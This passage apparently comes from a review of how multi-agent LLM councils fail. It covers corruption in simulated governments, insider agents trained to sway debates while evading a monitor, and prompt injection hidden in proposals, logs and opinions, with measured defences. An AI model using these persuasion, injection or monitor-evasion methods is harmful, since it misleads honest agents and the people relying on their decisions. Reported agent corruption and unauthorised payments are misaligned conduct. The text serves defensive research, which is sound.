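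The mediator also held an important office, because it wrote the compromise and so decided what the legislators voted on. Nobody tried to corrupt it in this experiment, so the results show the benefits of an honest mediator but not the damage a captured one could do.

### Authority structures and corruption

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) examined whether agents' conduct in office depends more on the structure of authority or on the choice of model. Each agent played a government institution, such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament, with its own goals and powers. A separate program called the Game Master passed messages, worked out the results of actions and updated the shared world. It introduced no corruption of its own and stopped agents from forcing one another to act.

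The agents worked under three templates. Vedanta and Kumaraguru label them communist, socialist and US federal but stress that they don't represent real countries, so plainer names are used here:

- *Centralised* (21 agents): power concentrated in a top executive tier, with central economic planning.
- *Parliamentary* (23 agents): an elected executive and parliament, a constitutional court, an electoral commission and formal roles for labour bodies.
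- *Federal* (28 agents): separate executive, legislative and judicial branches, with independent agencies and an audit office.

The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four small open models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 8 to 12 runs for each pairing of model and template. They cut the transcripts into 28,112 segments, which another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged for corruption. The judge rated abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and institutional harm from 0 to 5. The combined score was a weighted average of these ratings, with weights of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% respectively. A segment counted if the judge found corruption with at least 70% confidence and the combined score was at least 3.

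A run counted as a *governance failure* if it contained at least one such segment. It also counted as *core corruption* if such a segment fell into one of eight categories, such as bribery, theft, fraud or favouritism, and as *severe core corruption* if that segment's severity was at least 4. The table gives the percentage of runs that met each standard, in that order.

| Model | Centralised | Parliamentary | Federal |
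|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88 / 75 / 50 | 30 / 30 / 10 | 75 / 42 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 60 / 40 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 / 70 / 60 | 70 / 50 / 30 | 90 / 60 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 / 90 / 70 | 100 / 80 / 80 | 90 / 70 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

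Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure mattered more than the model, as long as the model wasn't already failing almost every time. Their figures support this only for the two commercial models. Averaged over those two, core corruption ranges from 15% in the parliamentary template to 51% in the federal one, a gap of 36 points, compared with 26 points between the models. The smallest Qwen model also wasn't failing almost every time, and including it reverses the comparison, with gaps of 27 points between templates and 37 between models. Across all six models, the averages range from 57% to 74% by template and from 23% to 100% by model. A company choosing an agent for office from this list would therefore reduce corruption more by picking the right model than by picking the right template.

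Their explanation for the exceptions is also doubtful. They suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm the effect of structure, but the model that failed every time has about 4 billion parameters and is far less capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest rates. Formal oversight doesn't explain the pattern either. The federal template had courts, a legislature and an audit office, yet Claude did worse there than under centralised power, while GPT-5 mini did better. The templates differ in their roles, economies and number of agents, so the experiment can't show which feature made the parliamentary one safer.

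The governance-failure rates are uncertain because there were few runs. Claude's rate was 10% in the parliamentary template (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 44.5%) and 80% in the federal template (44.4% to 97.5%). For GPT-5 mini, the intervals for the best and worst templates overlap more than these two do.

The scoring also needs care, because one wrong flag is enough to fail a run. On a sample of 200 segments, human raters agreed with 82% of the judge's findings of corruption, and the judge caught 74% of the cases that the humans identified. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly too low. This may be true of segments, but the failure rate for runs could still be too high. If all the study's segments come from the 180 runs in the table, each run has about 156 on average. A judge that wrongly flagged just 1% of innocent segments, with independent errors, would then fail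 79% of innocent runs. The actual rate of wrong flags must be much lower in at least one setting, because nine of Claude's ten parliamentary runs had no flags. Still, longer transcripts give the judge more chances to err, and the researchers acknowledge that transcript length varied.

The paper reports two checks that used only GPT-5 mini. The broad pattern remained without the political labels, and a simulated stock market produced similar failures. The paper also claims that light safeguards, such as a charter against bribes, reduce the risk in some settings, but it gives no results for them and marks every entry in its table of safeguard comparisons as not run.

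Core corruption is the least informative measure of procedural capture, even though it sounds the most precise. The categories closest to procedural capture, including state capture, electoral corruption and the sabotage of audits, count only towards governance failure. In Claude's centralised runs, four of ten were governance failures but only one involved core corruption, so the other three rested on categories outside the core. The paper doesn't break these down, so a tester can't tell whether an agent rigged a vote, leaked a secret or enforced a rule selectively.

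No agent in either simulation was instructed to capture the procedure, so neither simulation measures how well a group resists a deliberate attempt. A simple test using the voting cycle would be to give a chair agent the nine rankings and a reason to want the release, let it set the order of the votes, and record whether it puts the release last and whether any of the nine agents objects.

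## Rhetorical attacks: persuading honest agents to vote wrongly

The contractor who wants the flawed change released can succeed without a corrupt chair, duplicate voters or bribes if one council member can persuade the others without giving them good reasons. After such a rhetorical attack, each agent still votes sincerely for the answer it now rates as best. Unlike in prompt injection, the agents weigh the message as an argument and misjudge it.

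### Where argument ends and attack begins

Members of a council are supposed to persuade one another, so persuasion alone can't count as an attack. Two criteria for an attack look promising: whether the speaker intends to mislead, and whether the message would be just as persuasive if its conclusion were false. A speech can meet one criterion but not the other.

Suppose only the security agent has noticed that the change deletes customer records. It repeatedly warns, in alarming terms, that thousands of customers will lose everything tonight, and it wins over five of the eight members who favoured release. It does not intend to mislead anyone. Its influence depended on the truth if it named the faulty line and the five members checked it, because they would then have rejected a false alarm. If its tone persuaded them instead, a mistaken security agent would have persuaded them just as easily,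 and the council reached the right answer by luck.

Now suppose the sales agent has misread the test results and assures everyone, sincerely and with great confidence, that the change is safe. Its confidence would sway the others whether or not it was right. Something similar happened in *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, where three models, none of them an attacker, debated what disease, if any, a photographed plant had. Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as its reason for changing a verdict.

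A speaker can also mislead with true statements. The contractor's agent might accurately report the forty tests that the change passed and omit the one it failed. It would report the same forty passes whether or not the change was safe, so the report is no evidence of safety. The influence criterion must therefore depend on whether the conclusion is true, rather than whether each sentence is.

The council should consider intent when deciding how to respond to a speaker, expelling the contractor's agent but correcting the sales agent. For defence, influence matters more, because a council that defers to confident speakers is vulnerable to both. Influence is also easier to measure. A tester can have the same speaker argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, then record how often listeners switch to the speaker's answer. If 60% switch when the speaker is right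 and 55% when it is wrong, the listeners are barely distinguishing good arguments from bad ones.

That measurement needs a correct answer, as do most of the experiments below, which cover votes about facts. When members disagree about aims, a tester can still check whether someone misled the support-desk agent about how many calls a release will bring, but it is harder to define a wrongful appeal to that agent's priorities.

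### How one speaker moves several ballots

In the earlier calculation, nine independent agents that were each right 70% of the time produced a correct majority 90% of the time, or 81% if one agent always voted wrongly. Suppose that hostile agent can also speak before the vote, and its arguments cut each honest agent's accuracy from 70% to 50%. A correct majority still requires five of the eight honest agents to be right, and the chance of that falls to (56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256, or 36%.

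Taking away the attacker's vote hardly helps. The eight honest agents still produce a correct majority only 36% of the time and tie another 27%. Limiting each member to one vote doesn't limit its influence on how the others vote. These figures assume that the agents err independently, but one message that fools several agents correlates their errors, so the real figures could be better or worse.

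Debate gives the attacker several chances to persuade honest agents. In the usual design, each agent first answers alone, then spends a few rounds reading the others' answers and reasons and revising its own answer before the vote. An honest agent persuaded in the first round argues for the wrong answer in the next, and its argument looks like independent support to the remaining agents.

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed an adversary in debates of this kind and tracked the group's accuracy and the agents' agreement. The adversary's persuasiveness mattered a great deal, while adding agents or rounds did little to limit the damage. In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report that a single adversary can significantly influence the outcome through coherent, confident and misleading arguments.

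Ju and colleagues later rebuilt both attacks and ran them on the same questions. In each attack, the attacker drafted ten messages at a time and sent the most promising one. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 57.8% under Amayuelas and colleagues' method and to 56.4% under Kraidia and colleagues'. Each attack eliminated about one in six of the group's correct answers, a serious loss but one that a company might hope to tolerate.

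### An insider trained to persuade

An attacker does far more damage after practising on its targets. Ju and colleagues had three honest agents and one insider debate 400 test questions from MMLU-Pro, using three random seeds per question, for a total of 1,200 debates per attack. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B and the insider on the smaller Qwen3-4B. In each of three rounds, every agent gave an answer and a short argument. The honest agents then submitted final answers, and the majority of those three decided the result.

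Like any member, the insider could read the question and everyone's answers and arguments from earlier rounds. It also had the honest agents' instructions and transcripts of past debates, and had practised in a limited number of live ones. It could only write an argument and declare an answer, which was always a wrong option the researchers had picked at random beforehand. It could not see the other models' internals or alter their messages.

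| Attacker | Honest agents' accuracy | Debates in which a monitor identified the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% | 27.1% |
| Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% | 30.0% |
| Strongest earlier attack | 42.8% | 58.7% |
| Ju and colleagues | 25.4% | 13.0% |

The strongest earlier attack used a model that other researchers had trained to persuade one listener at a time, whereas the new insider learned to persuade a group. The insider's own answer was never counted, so the entire loss came from honest agents voting wrongly.

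The monitor was another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, which read each finished debate and either named the adversary or declared everyone honest. In 68.5% of debates, the adversary got a majority for its chosen wrong answer without being identified. The monitor also named an adversary in 20.5% of debates with no attack, so its accusations would be a poor basis for expelling agents.

According to Ju and colleagues, the insider learned to present an apparent derivation of the wrong answer, assert that answer confidently and claim that the group already agreed on it. In one example, the agents had to add 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all three honest agents first answered 10. The insider wrote that the numbers add up to 12 and declared a consensus on 12. An honest agent with neutral instructions then switched to 12 and credited the insider's calculation, although the other two honest agents still answered 10.

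In another debate, the insider gave the roots of 2r² + 3r − 2 = 0 as 1 and −2, and all three honest agents ended up with its answer. They could have caught the error in one line by substituting r = 1, which makes the left side 3 instead of 0.

The researchers had instructed one of the three honest agents to be extremely suggestible, but that can't explain most of the fall in accuracy. The three agents were right 25.4% of the time on average, so even if the suggestible one was always wrong, the two neutral ones were right at most 38% of the time on average.

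Other features of the test do limit what it shows. The honest agents had only one to three sentences for their arguments, too little to work through a hard problem. They also ran on one small model, and a council of much stronger models might catch false arithmetic. But the attack also worked on questions outside its training set, lowering accuracy by 38 to 53 percentage points on four other question sets, including medical and graduate-level science questions. It kept at least 89% of its effect when the researchers reworded the honest agents' instructions.

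Most of the damage came from the training. An untrained copy of the insider's model, with the same secret instructions, lowered accuracy only to 61.0%. A tester who only tells a model to mislead the group would measure a loss of 8 points, while a trained attacker causes a loss of about 43.

A separate experiment shows that how often agents agree without an attacker is a poor guide to how well they resist one. Ju and colleagues had agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 20, trained another insider to stop them, and then tested it on models it had not trained against. Without an attacker, groups running Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-12B agreed in 96% and 94% of games. With the insider present, the rate fell to 21% for the Qwen groups but only to 75% for the Gemma groups.

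More time didn't solve the problem either. In larger groups of four to eight honest agents, between 62% and 66% of attacked games remained undecided after 50 rounds, compared with 35% to 48% of games without an attacker.

### Numbers, capability, length and style

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) varied the sources of social pressure separately. One agent read a question and five peers' answers, each with a short reason, and then decided alone. The misleading peers all argued for the same wrong option. There was no debate or vote, so the setup isolates the effect on one council member of reading the others' opinions once.

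The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy, in per cent, on MMLU-Pro's science, mathematics and engineering questions. All six agents in a group ran the same model.

| Misleading peers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 51.0 | 47.8 | 41.2 | 29.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.7 | 57.7 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 23.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.5 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
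| Gemma3 12B | 38.2 | 37.8 | 34.2 | 20.3 | 10.3 | 0.5 |

One or two misleading peers did limited damage, and accuracy dropped steeply once they were a majority. Ko and colleagues compare this to human conformity, but the prompt partly explains it. They instructed the deciding agent to combine all its peers' views into one conclusion and to answer without explaining its reasons, so an agent that followed three peers out of five was close to following its instructions.

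Following misleading peers can also be sensible. By Condorcet's reasoning, several independent opinions are good evidence, and the agent had no way to know that these peers were coordinated. An attacker who holds several seats therefore gains extra votes and more influence over how honest agents vote.

A model that reasons at length before answering can also give in to this pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini was tested on BBQ, a test of social bias, alongside peers that ran GPT-4o. On questions about race where the text did not contain the answer, so that "unknown" was correct, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98.6% with two misleading peers to 66.8% with three.

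*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models are harder to persuade out of their initial beliefs than other models. The two results are compatible, because the deciding agent in Ko and colleagues' test had not committed to an answer before it read its peers' opinions. The paper also found that a reasoning model becomes much more persuasive when others can see its reasoning. A rule that makes council members publish their full reasoning could therefore make attackers more persuasive as well as honest members.

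More capable peers were usually more damaging. With three misleading peers, a deciding agent running Qwen2.5 7B answered 29.9% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly when the peers ran the same model and 22.6% when they ran the larger Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o is generally more capable than either, but accuracy with GPT-4o peers was 25.2%. Ko and colleagues suggest that models persuade members of their own family more easily. This comparison doesn't support their explanation very well, because Gemma3 12B peers lowered accuracy to 22.2% despite belonging to a different family.

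Longer arguments lowered accuracy more on some benchmarks than on others. When a single misleading peer expanded its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on BBQ questions where the text contained the answer fell from 81.4% to 71.9% for gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% for race. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by less than one point on average. Longer messages can also contain more arguments, so length itself may not have caused the drops. Attacks can also succeed with shorter messages. On medical questions, the strongest earlier attack in Ju and colleagues' comparison averaged 571 words per message and reduced the honest agents' accuracy to 45.3%. Their own insider averaged 118 words and reduced it to 33.7%.

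Ko and colleagues tested rhetorical style by having misleading peers stress their expertise, present formal logic and evidence, or appeal to emotion. With three such peers, appeals to credibility and logic lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy in every group of MMLU-Pro subjects. All three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points on BBQ questions whose text did not contain the answer, but none lowered it when the text contained the answer. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B was no easier to mislead with any of the styles.

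These comparisons probably understate the effect of style, because the supposedly neutral peers already had instructions to be persuasive, and some of those instructions allowed them to invent authorities.

A lone misleading peer did little harm in most of these tests, but the lone insider in the debates did severe damage. The insider had trained on its targets, spoke in three rounds, and was told to answer the specific reasons the others gave. Any of these differences could explain the result, but no single experiment has separated them. A council that withstands one misleading opinion may still fail against an opponent who argues back.

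### Filtering messages or training listeners

A group can defend itself by hiding suspicious messages from its members or by making the members harder to mislead. Ju and colleagues adapted three filters from earlier work, each of which determines what an honest agent reads from the previous round.

- *Support filter (W-MSR).* Each agent ignores one dissenting reply, the one whose answer has the least support among the replies it received.
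- *Confidence filter (CP-WBFT).* Each agent ignores replies from agents less confident than itself. The system calculates confidence from the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer, so an agent can't simply claim to be sure.
- *Verifier filter (SAC).* A language model scores the replies for reliability, and each agent ignores at most one reply that scores below its own.

Their fourth defence, *adversarial training*, changes the honest agents themselves. The researchers collected moments when an honest agent faced the insider's arguments, then used the agent's model to write several replies to each. They labelled a reply "consistent" if its answer matched the agent's answer at the same point in a debate without an attack, and "swayed" otherwise. They then trained the model on 5,652 pairs of replies to prefer the consistent reply in each pair.

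| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Support filter | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Verifier filter | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Confidence filter | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The support filter recovered just under half of the lost accuracy. It works best while the insider is alone, because once the insider has persuaded one honest agent, two agents argue for the wrong answer and the filter removes only one reply. In a larger council, the filter could also hide a warning from the only agent that has noticed a bug. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by only half a point in these debates, so lone dissenters probably didn't correct the group very often.

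The verifier had to spot bad arguments, which the honest agents were already failing to do. The confidence filter was the weakest of the three, even though Ju and colleagues gave it favourable conditions. It also needs access to each model's output probabilities, which a council may not have when a supplier runs the agent.

A filter's effect when there is no attack can vary by task. In the number game without an attack, the verifier filter cut the agreement rate from 45.8% to 25.1%, while the confidence filter raised it to 71.5%. Testing only cooperative agents would therefore make the confidence filter look like a clear success. When the insider joined, the agreement rate with that filter was 13.8%, about the same as with no filter.

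Adversarial training worked much better than the filters, and it also helped against attacks that weren't used in the training. After training against an earlier version of the insider, the honest agents resisted the final version. They also scored 68.1% against the strongest earlier attack, up from 42.8% before the training.

None of the defences was tested against an adaptive attacker. The insider was trained against undefended agents and never retrained against the filters or the hardened agents. A contractor who knew which defence the council used could practise against it. The accuracies under attack, including the 68.8%, are therefore best cases for each defence. The most useful next experiment would be to retrain the insider against the hardened agents and measure accuracy again.

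An easier defence is to warn the agents. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team-leader agent worked with an advisor that gave misleading advice, and the leader's standard prompt told it to beware of that advice. The leader's instructions, the task, and the number, order and names of the agents all strongly affected the outcome. A warning that works with one wording and one group of agents may therefore fail with others. A warning may also do harm when nobody attacks, as it did in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment.

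Sealed ballots would stop members from copying one another's votes, but they don't stop an attacker from speaking before the vote.

### Resistance to attack and resistance to correction

An agent that never changed its mind would resist every misleading argument. But it would also ignore a security agent that had found a bug, and the council would have no reason to hold a debate.

The training method is somewhat concerning because it rewarded an agent for keeping the answer it would have given without the insider, even when that answer was wrong. Ju and colleagues did not separately test whether the hardened agents still accept a good argument from a correct minority.

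In their number game, the attack failed to reduce agreement when five honest agents could communicate only through one stubborn member and the insider could reach only that member. Any number is as good as another in that game, so stubbornness does no harm as long as everyone settles on the same one. The trade-off would appear on a question of fact, where the same central member would block a correction just as effectively as it blocked the insider.

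The accuracy of 71.3% without an attack is evidence that the agents had not become too stubborn to learn from debate, since such agents might have scored lower. The strength of this evidence depends on how often honest debate offers a correction. The invented figures below illustrate possibilities that the published results can't distinguish.

| Agent | Accepts sound corrections | Accepts misleading arguments |
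|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% |
| After training, discerning | 75% | 5% |
| After training, stubborn | 10% | 5% |

The two trained agents would look the same in a test that contained only attacks. Suppose that on 10% of questions, each agent starts out wrong and then hears a sound correction. The discerning agent gains 7.5 points of accuracy and the stubborn one gains 1, so ordinary debates would reveal the difference. If corrections arise on only 1% of questions, the gap shrinks to less than a point, and random variation could hide it.

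A direct test would record each agent's answer before the debate. A peer would then argue for the right answer, with a sound reason, if the agent started out wrong, and for a wrong answer if it started out right. The tester would compare how often the agent switches in each case, before and after training. Successful training would sharply reduce switches to wrong answers and preserve most switches to right ones.

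The correct peer should sometimes argue as forcefully as the insider, with a confident tone and a step-by-step derivation, because the hardened agents may have learned to distrust that style instead of checking the steps. If so, they would reject the security agent when it argues most forcefully. The test should also include cases where the correct peer stands alone against a mistaken majority, since the council most needs to listen to it then.

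Agents with tools could also check claims for themselves. One line of code would have given the correct sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a trial run on copied data could show the council whether the change deletes records. These results would give agents a better reason to change their minds than another member's confidence, as long as the attacker can't tamper with the tool or its output. Ju and colleagues leave the study of agents with tools to future work.

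## Hidden instructions in proposals and ballots

The contractor who wrote the flawed change can also bypass the debate by putting an instruction to approve the release inside the proposal. An agent that reads the proposal may carry out the instruction. This attack is called prompt injection, and *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) attributes it to models' inability to reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content. An injection is direct if the attacker writes to the model as a user would, and indirect if the attacker plants the text in a document, web page or email that the model reads later.

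A language model receives its operator's instructions and the proposal as one stream of text. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types commands into a web form and the database behind it runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in that way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its powers.

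### Where persuasion ends and injection begins

A command bypasses an agent's judgement of the question, unlike persuasion, which works through it. The Record gives the example of a CV with a hidden line ordering that the CV be approved. A screening system might obey that line instead of reading it as part of the CV.

Suppose the contractor's proposal ends with "reviewers should approve". One agent may read this as the author's opinion, while another may treat it as part of its own task and vote yes. A tester can tell these agents apart by having each one rate the options on their merits and then vote in a separate step. An agent that rates the audit highest but votes for release has probably followed the instruction. The test can miss an injection because an agent may also adjust its ratings to fit the instruction.

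A harder case is a proposal that falsely states, "Company policy exempts this change from audit." An agent that believes this claim has reasoned correctly from a false premise, as in persuasion. But the premise is about the agent's own instructions, so believing it has much the same effect as obeying a command.

In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) distinguished prompt injection from persuasion partly by whom a text addresses. They told their detector to accept emotional language and false reasoning, but to flag any attempt to tell the AI how to treat the opinions it reads. That works when citizens write opinions and a model only summarises them. In a council whose reviewers are all agents, the same rule could forbid an ordinary recommendation, because it too is addressed to an AI.

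### Where untrusted text enters a vote

The closest real case to a rigged proposal comes from scientific publishing, where some conferences now use AI reviewers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites reports of papers containing instructions in white text on a white background, invisible to people but readable by software that extracts the text. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, now classes such instructions as research misconduct. Showing agents only what a human reader would see prevents this concealment, but a visible instruction can still work.

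Attackers can also use comments to influence a voting agent that takes forum sentiment into account, like the one Capponi and colleagues built. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), ten planted comments moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's average position on a political recall from −0.11, slightly against, to +0.16, slightly in favour. Choosing comments with a more extreme tone roughly doubled the effect across the models tested. Comments like these may contain no commands, in which case they work by persuasion and a filter that looks for commands won't catch them.

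Summaries are riskier because the voters may never see the original. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) planted text in computer logs that a small model, gpt-4o-mini, summarised for security staff. With no special defence, text that supplied a misleading context succeeded in 96% of summaries. Leaving the attack out of the summary or describing it mildly was enough. If the council's secretary writes the only version of the contractor's proposal that the nine members see, the contractor needs to fool only the secretary.

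Agents can also pass injections to one another in messages, and these attacks succeeded 31% of the time in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026). In one method that needs no command, a compromised agent writes so much that it pushes the receiver's own instructions out of the context window. Written ballots carry the same risk if a model reads them to draft the group's decision.

### An attack on a model that drafts the consensus

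Gudiño and colleagues tested whether text injected into a set of written opinions could change a model's summary of them. They used data from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people wrote opinions on policy questions, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, and a model drafted a statement of each group's common view. The researchers replaced one opinion with an injected text and had a model draft the statement again. A classifier labelled both statements as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the label changed in any direction.

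They sorted injected texts along four dimensions:

- *Form:* ordinary language, or machine-readable text that looks more like code. The experiments used only ordinary language.
- *Method:* telling the model to ignore its task, or supplying a fake finished answer followed by a new task.
- *Framing:* supporting or criticising the policy.
- *Rhetorical strategy:* a direct order, a claim that agreement is impossible, an emotional appeal, a false authority or misleading statistics.

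The tests covered 62 policy questions and three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B). Against Llama, attacks succeeded between 26% and 39% of the time on most topics. Across the three models, attacks that gave direct orders or claimed that agreement was impossible succeeded 35% to 52% of the time, compared with 25% to 32% for those that used emotional language or made-up statistics. Commands seem to work better than arguments, but nearly all the emotional and statistical texts also told the model what the statement should say, so the tests don't fully separate the two.

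In a second dataset of comments by Swiss parliamentary candidates, a single injected text still changed some statements even when more than 30 people had contributed. Success also depended on which party would benefit. Attacks on Llama that would have benefited unionist and socially conservative British parties succeeded between 41% and nearly 80% of the time, compared with generally less than 27% for the other parties. A tester who pushes a vote in only one direction could therefore badly misjudge the risk.

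*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a 2026 thesis, contains a later version of the study with seven models. In every model, ambiguous statements, including those from evenly divided groups, were easier to change than clear ones. Supportive attacks turned 79% of ambiguous statements into agreement, compared with 58% of statements that had expressed disagreement. Like Capponi and colleagues' agent, the system is weakest when votes are close.

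Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the attacker's words. Replacing an opinion also removes a real participant, so a group split three to two can become tied. Even without an attack, the models' statements failed to match the majority view in 57% to 62% of cases. The researchers kept only the cases where the original statement was right, so a change in the input could bring back ordinary errors, which then counted as successful attacks. The attacks clearly had some effect, though, because supportive texts moved statements towards agreement and critical texts towards disagreement.

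### What the mitigation achieved

Gudiño and colleagues combined three defences. A detector replaced suspicious opinions with a note that they had been deleted. Another model then reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a short list of reasons. Finally, the researchers trained the drafting model to list every position and work out the majority before writing.

The 2025 paper reports that success fell to between 0% and 1.9%, but those figures exclude ambiguous statements, which are the most easily changed. The thesis includes those statements and reports a much smaller improvement for Llama.

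| Defence | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

With no attack, the full set of defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements.

The detector caught 99.3% of the injected texts without flagging any real opinions, yet the error rate fell by only about ten points. Most of the remaining errors can't have come from injected text, because almost none was left. The model probably still couldn't work out the majority from the real opinions, which would explain why training it to count helped most.

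The 99.3% is a best case because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the policy that the detector applied, and no attacker adapted to the detector. The thesis acknowledges that anyone can study a published detector and write text to get past it.

### Why more voters of the same model don't help

Nine agents that read the same proposal also read the same injected text. Suppose the contractor's texts succeed against a certain model 60% of the time. If six in ten texts always work and the rest never do, either all nine copies of the model obey or none do, and the council is captured 60% of the time. If each copy instead has an independent 60% chance of obeying, at least five of the nine obey 73% of the time. In this second case, adding voters makes the council easier to capture, just as a majority vote among judges who are each usually wrong is wrong more often than a single judge.

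*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate weakens or strengthens such attacks, using agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o. When the attacker added injected text to the task that every agent received, the group gave a harmful answer 88% as often as a single agent did. When the attacker instead planted a false document in some agents' reference material, the group gave a wrong answer 74% as often as a single agent did. The two attacks had different aims, so the comparison is loose, but the results fit the idea that debate helps more when some agents haven't read the attacker's text.

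Debate made other damage worse. When injected text in a shared workspace contained a request for a file that the task didn't authorise, groups read or changed something without permission 1.93 times as often as a single agent. In one case, the task was only to update an address, but the group made an unauthorised payment, which the single agent did not.

Once most of a group has obeyed a hidden instruction, counting the answers differently cannot correct the result. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves this for rules that use only final answers and treat all voters and all answers alike. If five agents vote for release and four for the audit, the tally is the same whether the five or the four are honest. A rule that usually sides with an honest majority of five must therefore also usually side with a corrupted one.

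The paper proposes letting agents take turns writing one shared line of reasoning, so that a minority can correct an error before anyone commits to an answer. This substantially improved accuracy when most agents were corrupted. But only the corrupted agents saw their instructions. If the instructions are hidden in a proposal, every agent on the council reads them, and there may be no uncorrupted minority left.

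### Different models reading separately

An attacker facing a council of different models must find text that works on several of them. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with models that score other people's work. Their strongest attack, which improved its text by trial and error, succeeded in 43% to 74% of attempts against single models, 27% against a mixed committee of five, and 19% against a committee of seven.

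That comparison probably overstates the committees' advantage. The success rates for single models include any two-point change in a score, but the same attack changed the verdict only 24% to 54% of the time. If the committee figures refer to verdicts, the improvement is smaller. The paper also names only five models, so it is unclear which seven made up the larger committee. Committees needed 60% agreement to decide anything, so an attacker who benefits from a deadlock could gain by preventing agreement.

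Attacks also carry over between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker facing a council of different models would therefore do better to develop attacks against the most robust one.

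The contractor can exploit even a 0.5% success rate if it can rehearse on the same model. If it tries 200 texts, each with an independent 0.5% chance of working, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and it can then submit only that one. However, attackers in the competition could see the full conversation, which the contractor might not be able to do.

Newer models can be much harder to manipulate with injected text than the small ones in Gudiño and colleagues' study. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), injected text in documents succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, 56% against GPT-4o and 11% against Claude Sonnet 5. Claude never obeyed text telling it to override its instructions, and three other kinds of attack each succeeded at most 5% of the time. Since the average was 11%, at least one other kind must have succeeded considerably more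 often, and a company that tests only crude commands would miss that weakness.

Using different models helps only if each one reads the original documents instead of a shared summary.

### Marking data, fixed ballots and counting in code

Designers can mark the proposal as data, train models to ignore instructions inside it, or remove suspicious passages. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% to 17.3% when the prompt separated instructions from log text, to 13.2% when the researchers cleaned the text, and to 11.8% when they restricted the output format. These measures take little effort and are worth using, but even at the lowest rate, roughly one attack in nine still succeeds. In the thesis, training Llama to resist injected text lowered the error rate from 57.9% only to 46–47%, about the same reduction as the detector achieved alone.

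A fixed ballot protects the count better because a member that can submit only A, B or C has no room to include an instruction. The structured opinions in the thesis were weaker because they kept written reasons, which can carry an attack through the conversion. Dropping written reasons also stops members from proposing options that aren't on the list, but the council can collect such comments separately and keep them away from the count.

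Ordinary code should then do the counting. Hidden instructions can't change a short program's total, and the program applies the majority rule correctly every time, which the drafting models did less than half the time even without an attack. In the thesis, an agent that did the counting itself with a calculator still got 29.6% of statements wrong under attack, perhaps because it still had to interpret the opinions and write a statement that fitted the result.

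A fixed ballot and a program that counts the votes protect them only after the agents have cast them. A hidden instruction in the contractor's proposal can make an agent vote for release before then, and the program will count that vote like any other. The council can still limit the damage by giving voting agents no power except to vote, so that a hidden instruction can't also make them send a payment or open a file.

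## Safeguards in the voting procedure and the evidence for them

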